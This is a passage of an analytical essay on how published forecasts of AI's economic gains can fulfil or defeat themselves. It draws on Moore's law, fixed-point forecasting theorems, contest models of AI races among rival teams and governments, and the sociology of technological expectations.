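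Biggs also describes an experiment in which the operators of a music website reversed the popularity rankings it displayed. Downloads followed the false rankings at first, but the very best songs gradually climbed back. A belief about AI may similarly affect spending for a few years more than it affects what the technology eventually contributes.

### Models that change markets

Performativity is a wider idea that comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who coined the word "performative" for speech that does something instead of reporting something. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, retell the example Austin gave on BBC radio in 1956, in which a groom who says "I do" is getting married, not describing a marriage. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, explained this as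 the claim that economics "does things, rather than simply describing" a world it does not affect.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises MacKenzie's grades of performativity. The weakest is generic, in which people merely use a model. Performativity is effective if using the model changes what they do, and Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if using it makes the world more like the model. A finance ministry that pastes a growth forecast into its budget document is an example of the generic grade. If the ministry also moves money because of the forecast, the performativity is effective, but it is Barnesian only if this produces extra growth of the kind predicted.

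MacKenzie's best-known example is the pricing of options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as shares, at a price agreed in advance. In 1973 economists published the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for what an option should cost. (This Merton is the sociologist's son.) A new options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. According to CFA Institute's *Do Economists Make Markets?*, MacKenzie cites studies in which market prices moved closer to the model after its introduction. Brisset, an economist at the Université Côte d'Azur, describes MacKenzie's explanation that the model succeeded up to 1987 partly because traders used it to anticipate prices, and not only because it had found existing regularities.

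The idea of performativity can easily become trivial or absurd. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets consist of people doing things, so in a weak sense everything about them is performed. The absurd version, which MacKenzie himself calls crude, is that any option-pricing formula would have come true if sufficiently important people had proposed it. That seems wrong, because if a formula had priced options at ten times their value, traders who ignored it could have made a fortune by selling to those who believed it.

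MacKenzie and Bamford use "counterperformativity" for cases in which using a model undermines the model's own assumptions, not for cases in which a model is merely inaccurate. MacKenzie's *The Big Bad Wolf and the Rational Market* examines portfolio insurance, a technique based on option theory, and the stock market crash of 1987. Investors who use portfolio insurance sell as the market falls, to limit their losses. When many do this at once, their selling can push prices down in sudden jumps, contrary to standard option theory's assumption that prices move smoothly.

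PwC's best scenario for 2035 could also be self-defeating. Its 15% gain assumes that companies deploy AI responsibly and that the public trusts it. If the forecast leads companies to rush out careless products to get their share, people will trust AI less, which would undermine the forecast's own assumption.

### Which published forecasts can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible. He reasoned, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, that a forecast with authority and reach changes economic activity, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecaster could publish a figure corrected for this reaction, but people would react to the corrected figure too, and so on without end.

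In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, showed that the argument doesn't hold in general. They treated the outcome $y$ as a function $R$ of the published forecast $\hat{y}$. An accurate public forecast is then a number that the reaction leaves unchanged:

$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$$

In mathematical terms, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it is a fixed point. At least one such forecast must exist if the outcome stays within some range and a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

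Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from the lowest possible value to the highest. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction curve, which shows the outcome each published forecast would produce, starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal at least once, so at least one published forecast would be accurate.

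Suppose that an economy reacts to growth forecasts like this, with all figures in percent a year:

$$\text{growth} = 1.5 + 0.4 \times \text{forecast}$$

| Published forecast | Growth that follows | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 too low |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 too high |
| 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 too high |

The only forecast that comes true is 2.5. A forecast of 7 gives businesses enough confidence to raise growth to 4.3, which is still far below the forecast. Its publisher could truthfully claim that it had a large effect on the economy, even though a critic would be right that it had failed.

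The equation has the same form as one in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), where the outcome drifts part of the way from what would have happened towards the forecast. If growth would have been 2.5 with no forecast and the drift is 40%, growth is 0.6 × 2.5 plus 0.4 times the forecast, which is the same equation. On this reading, the forecast of 2.5 is accurate but not self-fulfilling, because growth would have been 2.5 without it. The forecast of 7 adds 1.8 points to growth.

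A forecast can be self-fulfilling if people were too pessimistic before it was published. If they would otherwise have expected growth of 1%, actual growth would have been 1.9%, and publishing a forecast of 2.5% would raise it to 2.5%. The forecast would come true only because it corrected unjustified pessimism. An optimistic AI forecast could work this way if companies were ignoring useful software, but a forecast of 7% would still not come true, however optimistic people became.

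For a forecast to lift an economy well beyond what people already had reason to expect, the reaction has to be much stronger. Suppose that businesses hold back unless they expect growth of at least 4%, and that the economy grows by 2% if the forecast is below that level and by 6% otherwise. Forecasts of 2% and 6% would then both come true, so the forecaster's choice would determine how fast the economy grows. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains when this can happen by separating "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome correctly in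 private. A company that builds data centres because its rivals are building them is a tracker, and one that stays out of a crowded market is a hermit. How strongly forecasts affect total investment depends on the mix of trackers and hermits.

### Finding the right number

The 1954 theorem proves that an accurate public forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how many people will believe the forecast, and that the correct forecast changes with the degree of belief. Nobody has measured such a function for AI growth forecasts. PwC and Goldman Sachs did not try to include one, so their figures cover the effects of the technology but not the effects of publishing the figures.

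A forecaster can find the right number by trial and error only if growth reacts mildly to the forecast. In the example, publishing 7 gives 4.3, publishing 4.3 gives about 3.2, and publishing 3.2 gives about 2.8, so the forecasts close in on 2.5. If each extra point of forecast added 1.2 points of growth, a forecaster who started slightly above the right number would move further from it with every correction. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) objected when a philosopher took them to have proved that trial and error finds the answer. In any case, growth in 2035 will happen only once, so a forecaster can revise the prediction many times beforehand but can't see the outcome and try again.

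If the reaction to a forecast is sudden, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose a government will restrict AI if the official forecast reaches 4%, and growth would be 3% with restrictions and 5% without. Any forecast of 4% or more then produces 3% growth, and any lower forecast produces 5%, so no forecast is right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think smooth reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

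Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can match outcomes on average even when people react suddenly to a forecast. In the example of the restrictions, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between publishing 3.99% and 4%. Growth would be 5% half the time and 3% the other half, so the forecast and the outcome would both average about 4%, but each single forecast would miss by about a point. Perdomo concluded that such forecasts are always achievable but often undesirable, since they can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them. His method also needs many rounds of publishing forecasts and observing outcomes.

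Repeated rounds of prediction and response are easier to get in machine learning, which now has its own literature on the problem. If a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip and so shows it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, which makes it a fixed point for models instead of numbers. They showed that repeated retraining reaches such a point under certain conditions, including that people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data no longer give any reason to change the model, even though a better one may exist.

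### Hard cases

Suppose that the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast is right and the American economy grows by 2.5% in 2030. Even if some people invested because of the forecast, it was self-fulfilling only if growth would have been different without it. If growth would have been 2.3%, publication added 0.2 points, and only that part of the forecast was self-fulfilling. The effect also depends on how many forecasts the comparison removes. Removing one might change nothing, since investors who never saw PwC's $15.7 trillion could have read a similar number from McKinsey, but removing all of them might change a lot.

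A forecast can also produce spending without the output it promised. Biggs classes an investment bubble as self-fulfilling for a while and self-refuting in the end. His clearest example is Charles Ponzi, who in 1920 promised 50% in 45 days from trading postal coupons and never tried to trade them. He paid early investors with later investors' money, and each payment seemed to confirm the promise. In July about 20,000 people invested. Unlike Ponzi's fraud, data centres run real software for paying customers, but an honest boom can create a similar illusion. Companies buy chips because of a forecast, the chipmaker's profits rise, and investors take those profits as evidence that the forecast was right. If the software then fails to raise productivity, the forecast was effective in MacKenzie's sense but not self-fulfilling. It would be self-defeating only if the overbuilding caused a slump that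 kept growth lower than it would otherwise have been.

A forecast's wording can affect whether it is self-fulfilling. A building boom could make Musk's guess for 2027 come true because he didn't specify where the growth would come from, but it could not make a forecast of total factor productivity come true.

Merton also gave the example of two governments that become convinced war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Two governments that read a growth forecast as a forecast of power can fall into the same pattern, each taking the other's crash programme as proof that it was right to start its own. Their hostility could make the growth forecast fail, for instance if the two countries stop selling each other chips. Such beliefs can take hold on thin evidence because,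 as Biggs explains, people act before they know when one mistake is much worse than the other and waiting is dangerous. Depositors lose little by withdrawing money from a sound bank but could lose everything by leaving it in a bad one, and a government may think about a rival's AI programme in the same way.

Forecasts that provoke precautions are the hardest to judge afterwards. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% in 2030. If Congress took this as a prediction and funded a large retraining programme, and unemployment then peaked at 7%, the figure would have been a self-defeating forecast, and its failure would be welcome. But Korinek and colleagues intended it as a scenario, and in that sense it would not have been wrong, because the retraining changed the assumptions about how workers find new jobs. An observer in 2031 would see only the two figures, so critics could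 call the original alarmist and defenders could say it had prevented a disaster. Settling the dispute would require estimating what unemployment would have been without the programme.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that it would keep doing so. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. The industry roughly kept to that pace for decades, which makes Moore's law the standard example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted.

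Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law became a plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which firms, investors and governments used to coordinate research years ahead. Such a plan is useful because a new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software at the same time. A machine maker will not spend billions unless it expects the rest to be ready, and a shared timetable gives it a reason to expect that. Scholars of technology describe a looser version of this process, in which promises attract money and the money creates pressure to deliver. In 1996 Moore himself called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that did not keep up with it would be left behind.

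Moore's forecast is a doubtful case of a self-fulfilling forecast by Biggs's definition. Unlike Merton's depositors, the chipmakers knew that they were working to a timetable. The forecast also wasn't false at the start, since it extended a trend that Moore had observed. Chips would surely have improved without it, but it probably changed the pace by getting everyone to aim for the same date.

The more serious objection is that a shared expectation could help chipmakers keep raising transistor counts only because physics also allowed it. Carmakers could have published a roadmap in which fuel economy doubled every two years, but they would have missed it within a few doublings however firmly they believed in it. Chipmakers themselves had planned for the clock speed of processors, the number of cycles they complete per second, to keep rising as it had for decades alongside the number of transistors.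 In the mid-2000s it stalled at a few gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. Transistor counts kept climbing at the same companies, which had much the same money and confidence as before.

How far a growth forecast can fulfil itself is limited by how much work AI can do and how fast organisations can adopt it. Belief in a forecast can attract money for chips and power stations, but it can't make an unreliable system reliable, although the extra money may speed up the research that does. Moore's law also depended on far fewer companies. A few dozen made or supplied advanced chips, and each could check its progress against the industry's roadmap. GDP depends on millions of employers, who don't lose customers for falling behind a growth forecast. Moore's law is therefore better evidence that forecasts can speed up the building of AI than that they can speed up the whole economy.

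### RAND on AI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law to argue that reflexivity can be useful, since shared timelines for AGI could help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and new regulation. But they also point out that pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. The idea is an old one at RAND, where a Harvard graduate student on the 1967 summer programme wrote a paper about "self-affecting predictions" in elections and the stock market.

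They see a particular danger in forecasters and people at AI laboratories sharing friends, sources and employers' interests, because both groups can be wrong in the same direction. Optimistic or pessimistic stories may then reinforce themselves, or provoke regulation that changes the course of the technology in ways nobody intended. They advise allowing for this when acting on a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues do not estimate how large any of these effects are for AI. Their only worked example is Moore's law, which comes from an industry that had agreed to follow the forecast. They also overlook these effects in their own list of evidence. They rate capital investment as a "high" robustness signal about the arrival of AGI because it reveals what the industry believes, though they caution that markets can be irrational. But they also write that optimistic forecasts drive funding. To the extent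 that this is true, a surge of investment is partly a result of the forecasts, and an investor who treats the two as independent reasons to expect rapid progress counts the same opinion twice.

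## When a large predicted gain becomes a race

Believing that AI will add trillions to the economy gives a government a reason to invest in it, but not necessarily a reason to hurry. Suppose meteorologists predict better rainfall, worth $100 billion, for two neighbouring countries. Neither has a reason to race, because the rain will fall on both. But if geologists find $100 billion of oil under the countries' disputed border, each has a strong reason to drill first.

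The difference is the contested share, the part of a predicted gain that goes to whoever is ahead. It is zero for the rain and close to 100% for the oil. AI is somewhere in between, and forecasts of its economic gains rarely include an estimate of this share.

### A contest between two rivals

Economists have a standard model of such contests, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. Two rivals compete for a prize worth $V$. Each spends money to win it, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so someone who spends 30 against 10 wins three times out of four. Neither gets the money back. If one rival spends $x$ and the other spends $y$, the first can expect to end up with

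$$\frac{x}{x+y}V - x$$

It should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

$$\frac{y}{(x+y)^2}V = 1$$

Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so $y = x$, the condition becomes $V/4x = 1$, and each spends $V/4$.

For a prize of 80, each rival spends 20 and comes out 20 ahead on average. A rival that cut its spending to 10 would win a third of the time and come out about 17 ahead on average, and one that raised its spending to 30 would come out 18 ahead. Neither has a reason to change, although both would be better off if they agreed to spend 1 each, since their chances would still be even.

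Now let $G$ be the predicted gain and $s$ the contested share. The prize is only $sG$, because the two rivals get the rest whoever wins. Each spends $sG/4$. The last column assumes that they split the uncontested part equally.

| Predicted gain | Contested share | Each rival spends | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 30 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 20 | 180 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 80 | 120 |

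A forecast can therefore intensify a race by raising the gain people expect, the share they think is contested, or both. A reader who accepts Goldman Sachs' 7% gain but thinks only a tenth of it is contested should compete about as hard as one who accepts Acemoglu's 0.71% and thinks the leader will take it all. Each sees about 0.7% of GDP at stake and would spend a quarter of that.

The rivals may also disagree about the stakes. Suppose one government thinks the prize is worth 80, the other thinks it is worth 20, and each knows what the other thinks. The first spends 12.8 and the second spends 3.2, for a total of 16. If both thought the prize was worth 80, they would spend a total of 40, so a forecast that persuades only one side does much less to start a race than one that persuades both.

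The model leaves out a lot, including a finish date and anything like a safety test. Its spending affects only who wins, whereas money spent on AI also pays for research and computers that may increase the gain for everyone. But the model does show that anyone deciding whether to race needs to know more than the size of the predicted gain.

### What the published splits reveal

PwC's 2017 report is the best-known forecast that divides the gain among regions. Its economists estimated that AI could raise China's GDP in 2030 by 26.1%, or $7.0 trillion, and North America's by 14.5%, or $3.7 trillion. The two gains total $10.7 trillion, about 70% of the world's gain. Northern Europe's GDP would rise by 9.9% and Latin America's by 5.4%. Quartz reported that almost half of the gains would go to China.

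PwC's economists did not model a race, though their figures look like the results of one. They gave China a larger gain because manufacturing makes up so much of its economy and because its companies reinvest more of their profits. They gave poorer countries smaller gains because they expected AI adoption there to be slow. In this account, China's $7.0 trillion would not move to America if an American laboratory released a better model first. PwC wrote that "all economies should benefit".

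The split therefore doesn't reveal the contested share, and readers can assume almost any figure. Someone who thinks each region will get its predicted gain regardless of who leads sees nothing to fight over. Someone who treats the gap between China's and North America's gains as the leader's reward sees $3.3 trillion at stake, and in the contest model each side would spend about $0.8 trillion. If the winner is assumed to get the whole $10.7 trillion, each side would spend about $2.7 trillion.

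PwC's language sometimes encouraged competitive readings of its forecast. The 2017 report warned businesses that the front-runners' customer data could eventually make their advantage "unassailable". A later report for policymakers, *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, mentioned the $15.7 trillion and said it was no surprise "governments are eager to claim their share". It also listed a global race for supremacy as one of AI's economic risks, because first movers could quickly monopolise their markets and governments might step in to protect local industries.

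In its 2018 paper *Notes from the AI frontier*, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that AI could make leading countries 20 to 25% better off by 2030, and developing countries 5 to 15%. It also estimated that companies that adopted AI early could roughly double their cash flow, while those that never adopted it could lose about a fifth of theirs.

In McKinsey's figures, a lagging country still gains, so its government could reasonably catch up at its own pace, but a lagging company ends up poorer than it started. If two companies each have a cash flow of 100 and expect one of them to double it while the other falls to 80, their combined gain is only 80, but the difference between winning and losing is 120, so each would spend 30 in the contest model. The contested share is 150%, because the winner takes the whole gain plus 20 of the loser's original cash flow. McKinsey's estimates therefore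 gave company directors a much stronger reason to hurry than they gave finance ministers.

Newer figures on companies are harder to interpret. PwC's *Decoding ROI from AI*, based on interviews with 1,217 executives, reports that 20% of companies capture 74% of the value AI creates, according to Politis' *AI Value Concentrated Among Top 20% of Companies, PwC Finds*. The leaders may have taken business from the other 80%, which would be a reason to race, or they may have found uses for AI that the others haven't tried yet.

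Some publishers assert, without giving figures, that most of the gain is contested. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Technology companies have pushed the same idea in Washington, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes.

### The White House and a second Great Divergence

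In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI will cause another "Great Divergence". Historians use that term for the period when the Industrial Revolution made industrialising countries grow much faster than the rest of the world. The Council gave no forecast of its own, but it listed other people's estimates of the gain in GDP, from about 1% to more than 45%, and compared countries on AI investment, performance and use.

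The Council's economists tried to narrow the range by noting that AI investment had raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, which seemed to them to rule out the lowest estimates. The argument is weak because the lowest estimates are of AI's effect on productivity, not of the GDP that comes from building data centres.

The Council's evidence on who is ahead is mixed. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, and the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. But the gap between countries' models was small. Seven countries had a model in the world's top 200, and the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. Use was spread more widely still. Americans accounted for 19% of ChatGPT's traffic, and middle-income countries for half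 of all generative AI use in 2024, though low-income countries accounted for less than 1%.

One study in the Council's list does predict a divergence. Cristian Alonso and colleagues estimated that AI could raise American GDP by 4.7% to 19.5% in the long run, depending on the kind of worker it replaces. If it mostly replaces unskilled workers, rich countries pull away from poor ones and the American gain is near the top of the range. The countries left behind are those with many unskilled workers, and worrying about them would give a government no reason to beat China to the next model.

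The Council's evidence, including its historical comparison, supports adopting AI much more strongly than being first to build it. The Great Divergence separated countries that industrialised from those that did not. Britain industrialised first, but the United States and Germany followed and grew rich too, and the American economy overtook the British one. The Council still presented its findings as groundwork for "American AI dominance" and quoted President Trump saying that "America is going to win it".

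### Trading safety for speed

Rivals can also compete by cutting safeguards, which costs them no money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of care, $k$, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus care wins. Its AI works with probability $k$ and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.6 has a 40% chance of disaster. When $\mu$ is high, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

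The model also includes enmity, $e$. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and $1-e$ to each of the others. When $e=0$, teams don't mind who wins, and when $e=1$, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are $n$ teams, none of which knows how capable any of them is, itself included. A team that cuts its care by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by $\mu$, and winning is better than losing by $ek$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when

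$$k = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about rivals raises the risk of disaster. Two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing about each other, and 67% if each can see the other's capability. When capabilities are visible, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the runner-up is close. A published ranking that puts rivals a few months apart gives them this information.

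Enmity sounds like hatred, but two companies that care only about money have it too. If they split the uncontested part of a gain equally, the winner gets $(1+s)G/2$ and the loser gets $(1-s)G/2$. Measured against the winner's gain, that is an enmity of

$$e = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

Two teams with $\mu = 1$ therefore start to cut corners when the contested share passes one third. At a contested share of 0.2, enmity is 0.33 and both teams take full care. At 0.8, enmity is 0.89 and the chance of disaster is 44%.

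The size of the gain doesn't affect how much care the teams take here, because the winner loses the gain if there is a disaster. It does matter if a disaster would also destroy things people already have. If each team would lose a further 100 in a disaster and the contested share is 0.8, two teams take full care when the gain is 100. When the gain is 400, they choose a care level of 0.72 and accept a 28% chance of disaster. With a contested share of 0.2, they take full care no matter how large the gain is. A bigger forecast makes these teams more reckless only if they already believe that the leader will take a large share of the gain.

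Governments that distrust each other have some enmity even without a predicted economic gain, so their threshold may be lower than a third. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

Their model assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that only the winner matters, so it can't be evidence that AI development is like that. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs, argues that it is misleading to treat AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". The model also assumes that a careful team is always slower, but a company may also lose time if its product fails for customers.

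### Whether the leader takes most of the gain

People who think that AI will reward the leader far more than anyone else usually rely on four premises:

1. Whoever builds the best AI gains the most from it.
2. The leader stays ahead long enough for the lead to matter.
3. The leader can stop the gains from spreading to customers and imitators.
4. A rival's gain is a loss to everyone else.

The claim that the best AI brings the biggest gain is a version of an older theory that great powers rise by being first to master a disruptive new industry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls this the leading-sector theory. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review of Ding's book for the IMF's magazine, traces the theory's popularity to historians such as Paul Kennedy. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had looked for lessons for AI in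 the first and second industrial revolutions and the rivalry between the United States and Japan, and that all three cases contradicted the theory.

In the 1980s, Japan led the world in consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's, but it never did. Ding attributes this to American businesses outside those industries making better use of computers. A general-purpose technology, one useful in nearly every part of the economy, produces economic gains mainly through the thousands of ordinary firms that adopt it.

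Adoption on this scale is slow. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, gives the example of electric motors in factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains in productivity came only after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

Ding accepts that countries compete over technology. Wellisz sums up the book by saying that the infrastructure for spreading it "will decide which nation owns the future". But Ding thinks the competition lasts for decades, and that a government gets ahead by training engineers and helping small firms adopt new tools. These policies help its citizens even if the country never overtakes another, and they don't require skipping safety tests. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) makes a similar recommendation, contrasting a sprint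 to artificial general intelligence with an "AI diffusion marathon". Ding also thinks that China is worse at spreading new technology than most commentators assume, according to Lawfare. If he is right, Americans have less reason to fear being overtaken.

The best reply to Ding is that AI may be able to help with its own adoption, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI system might rewrite a company's software, retrain its staff and plan the reorganisation, which would shorten the decades Ding expects adoption to take. His three cases can't settle this, because none of them involved a technology with that ability.

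### How long a lead lasts

The claim that a lead lasts does not fit recent experience well. An 11-month gap between the best American model and Israel's is short compared with the years a hospital takes to change how it works. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the top place on benchmarks changes hands monthly and brings no lasting advantage. It compares AI to platforms such as cloud services, where several winners can coexist and each one's success depends on how many people adopt it.

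The usual reply is recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which speed up the work further. This could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month delay makes the leader's system 64 times as capable.

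Rendall and colleagues think an early form of this process may already be under way, because AI coding agents do so much AI engineering. They also report doubts, since brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, and espionage could make any lead short-lived. A follower that stole the leader's model every few months would never fall 64 times behind. The example is also about capability, and a system 64 times as capable by some measure would not make its owner 64 times as rich.

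### Who keeps the gains

Even a lasting lead is worth less if customers get most of the benefit. A lawyer who pays $200 a month for an AI system that saves her ten hours of work gains far more than the company that sold it, wherever that company is based. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), also by Ding and Dafoe, argues that AI's benefits spread so widely, and take so long to arrive, that private investors will struggle to capture most of them. In the contest model, this means the contested share is low.

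A leader could change that by refusing to sell. A company with a much better system might use it to enter other industries itself, and a government might stop its companies from exporting. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that almost all Chinese AI models are trained on American hardware, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Whatever the security case for these controls, they raise the contested share. A government that could lose access to the technology by falling out with the leader has a new reason to build its own. Acting on the belief that AI's gains go to the leader can therefore make it true, even if the gains would otherwise have spread widely.

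### A rival's gain

In ordinary economics, a rival's gain can benefit other countries, because a richer country buys more from them and sells them better goods. If Chinese buyers spent two cents of every extra dollar on North American products, the $7.0 trillion gain PwC predicted for China would bring North American companies $140 billion of sales a year. But PwC also expected China to export more AI-enabled products to North America as its productivity caught up, and gave this as one reason North America's boost would be smaller in later years. Those imports would benefit shoppers but take business from some manufacturers. That lost business is the part of the gain the countries would compete over, and it is much smaller than $7.0 trillion.

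The gains from trade may not reassure a government that cares about power, because a neighbour that doubles its output could also double its army, even if it shares the profits generously. Some writers believe that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it. If that is possible, the gain in power is almost wholly contested, however widely the economic gains spread. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version of this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

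Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such a first strike even if a superintelligence planned it. The threatened country could change how it hides its submarines, for example, and would have some warning. The dispute depends on what a superintelligence could do against a prepared enemy. Nobody can test that at present, and growth forecasts contain no information about it. Rendall and colleagues add that the first country to build superintelligence might lose control of it, in which case nobody would have won the prize.

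Most growth forecasts also exclude the conditions in which these replies are strongest. The Council of Economic Advisers left artificial general intelligence out of its analysis, and Goldman Sachs' economists assumed that AI would spread through workplaces over many years. Under those assumptions, followers have time to catch up and the contested share is probably low. Recursive improvement belongs with forecasts of explosive growth, such as Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which GDP gains 32.4%. Suppose the contested share is 0.8 in that scenario and 0.1 in the modest one, where the gain is 1.6%. Each of two equal rivals would then spend about 6.5% of GDP in the extreme scenario and 0.04% in the modest one, or about 160 times as much, although the gain is only 20 times as large. A politician who quotes a cautious forecast to show that AI will be valuable, and then cites superintelligence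 to show that the winner will take everything, combines the gain from one scenario with the contested share from another.

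## Who publishes the forecasts and how the figures travel

Politicians can mix scenarios in this way partly because growth forecasts often reach them without the underlying assumptions. A figure may pass from the economist who calculated it through a consultancy's press office, a newspaper and a speechwriter before a minister quotes it, and each of these intermediaries has its own reasons for repeating it. Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how predictions about technology spread, and they argue that a prediction can change people's behaviour even if they don't believe it.

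### How a promise becomes a requirement

The central idea of the sociology of expectations comes from Harro van Lente's thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). Van Lente claimed that people turn promises about a technology into requirements that others then have to meet.

The cycle starts with a vague promise, such as that AI will make hospitals more productive. The promise attracts money, and the funder wants something more definite in return. So a software company agrees that within three years its product will cut the time a radiologist spends on each scan by a fifth. Engineers now work to that target, and the funder checks their progress against it. The cycle then repeats, and the company's next promise is more credible if the engineers met the target. If they missed it, the company may promise less or lose the funder.

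Van Lente co-wrote the field's best-known review, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), with Mads Borup and two other colleagues. They argued that most innovation is tied to ideas about the future, and that people who make promises may later have to answer for them.

In Merton's story, the bank fails because depositors believe a rumour. A depositor who doubts the rumour may still join the queue, but only because he believes others believe it. Van Lente's cycle requires even less belief. Suppose a government reads that AI will add a percentage point to annual growth and tells its research council to favour projects that use AI. A soil scientist who thinks the forecast is nonsense still adds some AI to her next application because she expects to lose without it, and her university hires a data scientist to help her. A year later, the government counts her project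 as evidence that AI is spreading through science.

Asking officials and scientists whether they believe growth forecasts would therefore miss some of the forecasts' influence. Discrediting the forecast might not reduce that influence much, because the research council's rule would stay in force until somebody changed it.

Growth forecasts are weaker than most promises in one respect, because no one is responsible for adding 15% to world GDP in the way that a team of engineers is responsible for meeting a target for reading scans. Someone has to turn the forecast into a funding rule, a deadline or a line in a company's strategy before it binds anyone. Rivalry can speed this up, because a director who hears that competitors have an AI strategy may demand one by the next board meeting. Van Lente used the worldwide race to develop high-definition television as one of his cases.

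In *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, Vicsek applied these ideas to predictions about AI and jobs. She found that the main expert positions treat technology as the cause of change, divide into polarised camps and obscure how uncertain the future is. She argues that this closes off alternatives by making some conversations easy and others hard. For example, a ministry that has spent a year arguing about how many jobs AI will destroy may never discuss which kinds of AI its hospitals should buy. Vicsek recommends backcasting, in which people choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Because her paper interprets the debate and doesn't measure anyone's decisions, it is better evidence that predictions narrow the discussion than that they change policy.

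People can also agree on a forecast while expecting different things from it. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, a case study of a humanitarian organisation, describes how optimistic expectations of AI motivated the staff. They seemed to agree, but specialists had competing visions of what they were building, and the future they expected proved hard to bring about as planned. A GDP forecast makes this kind of agreement easy because it doesn't specify what the AI will do, so a chipmaker, a health minister and a trade union could all welcome the same 7% figure.

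### Organisations that sell expectations

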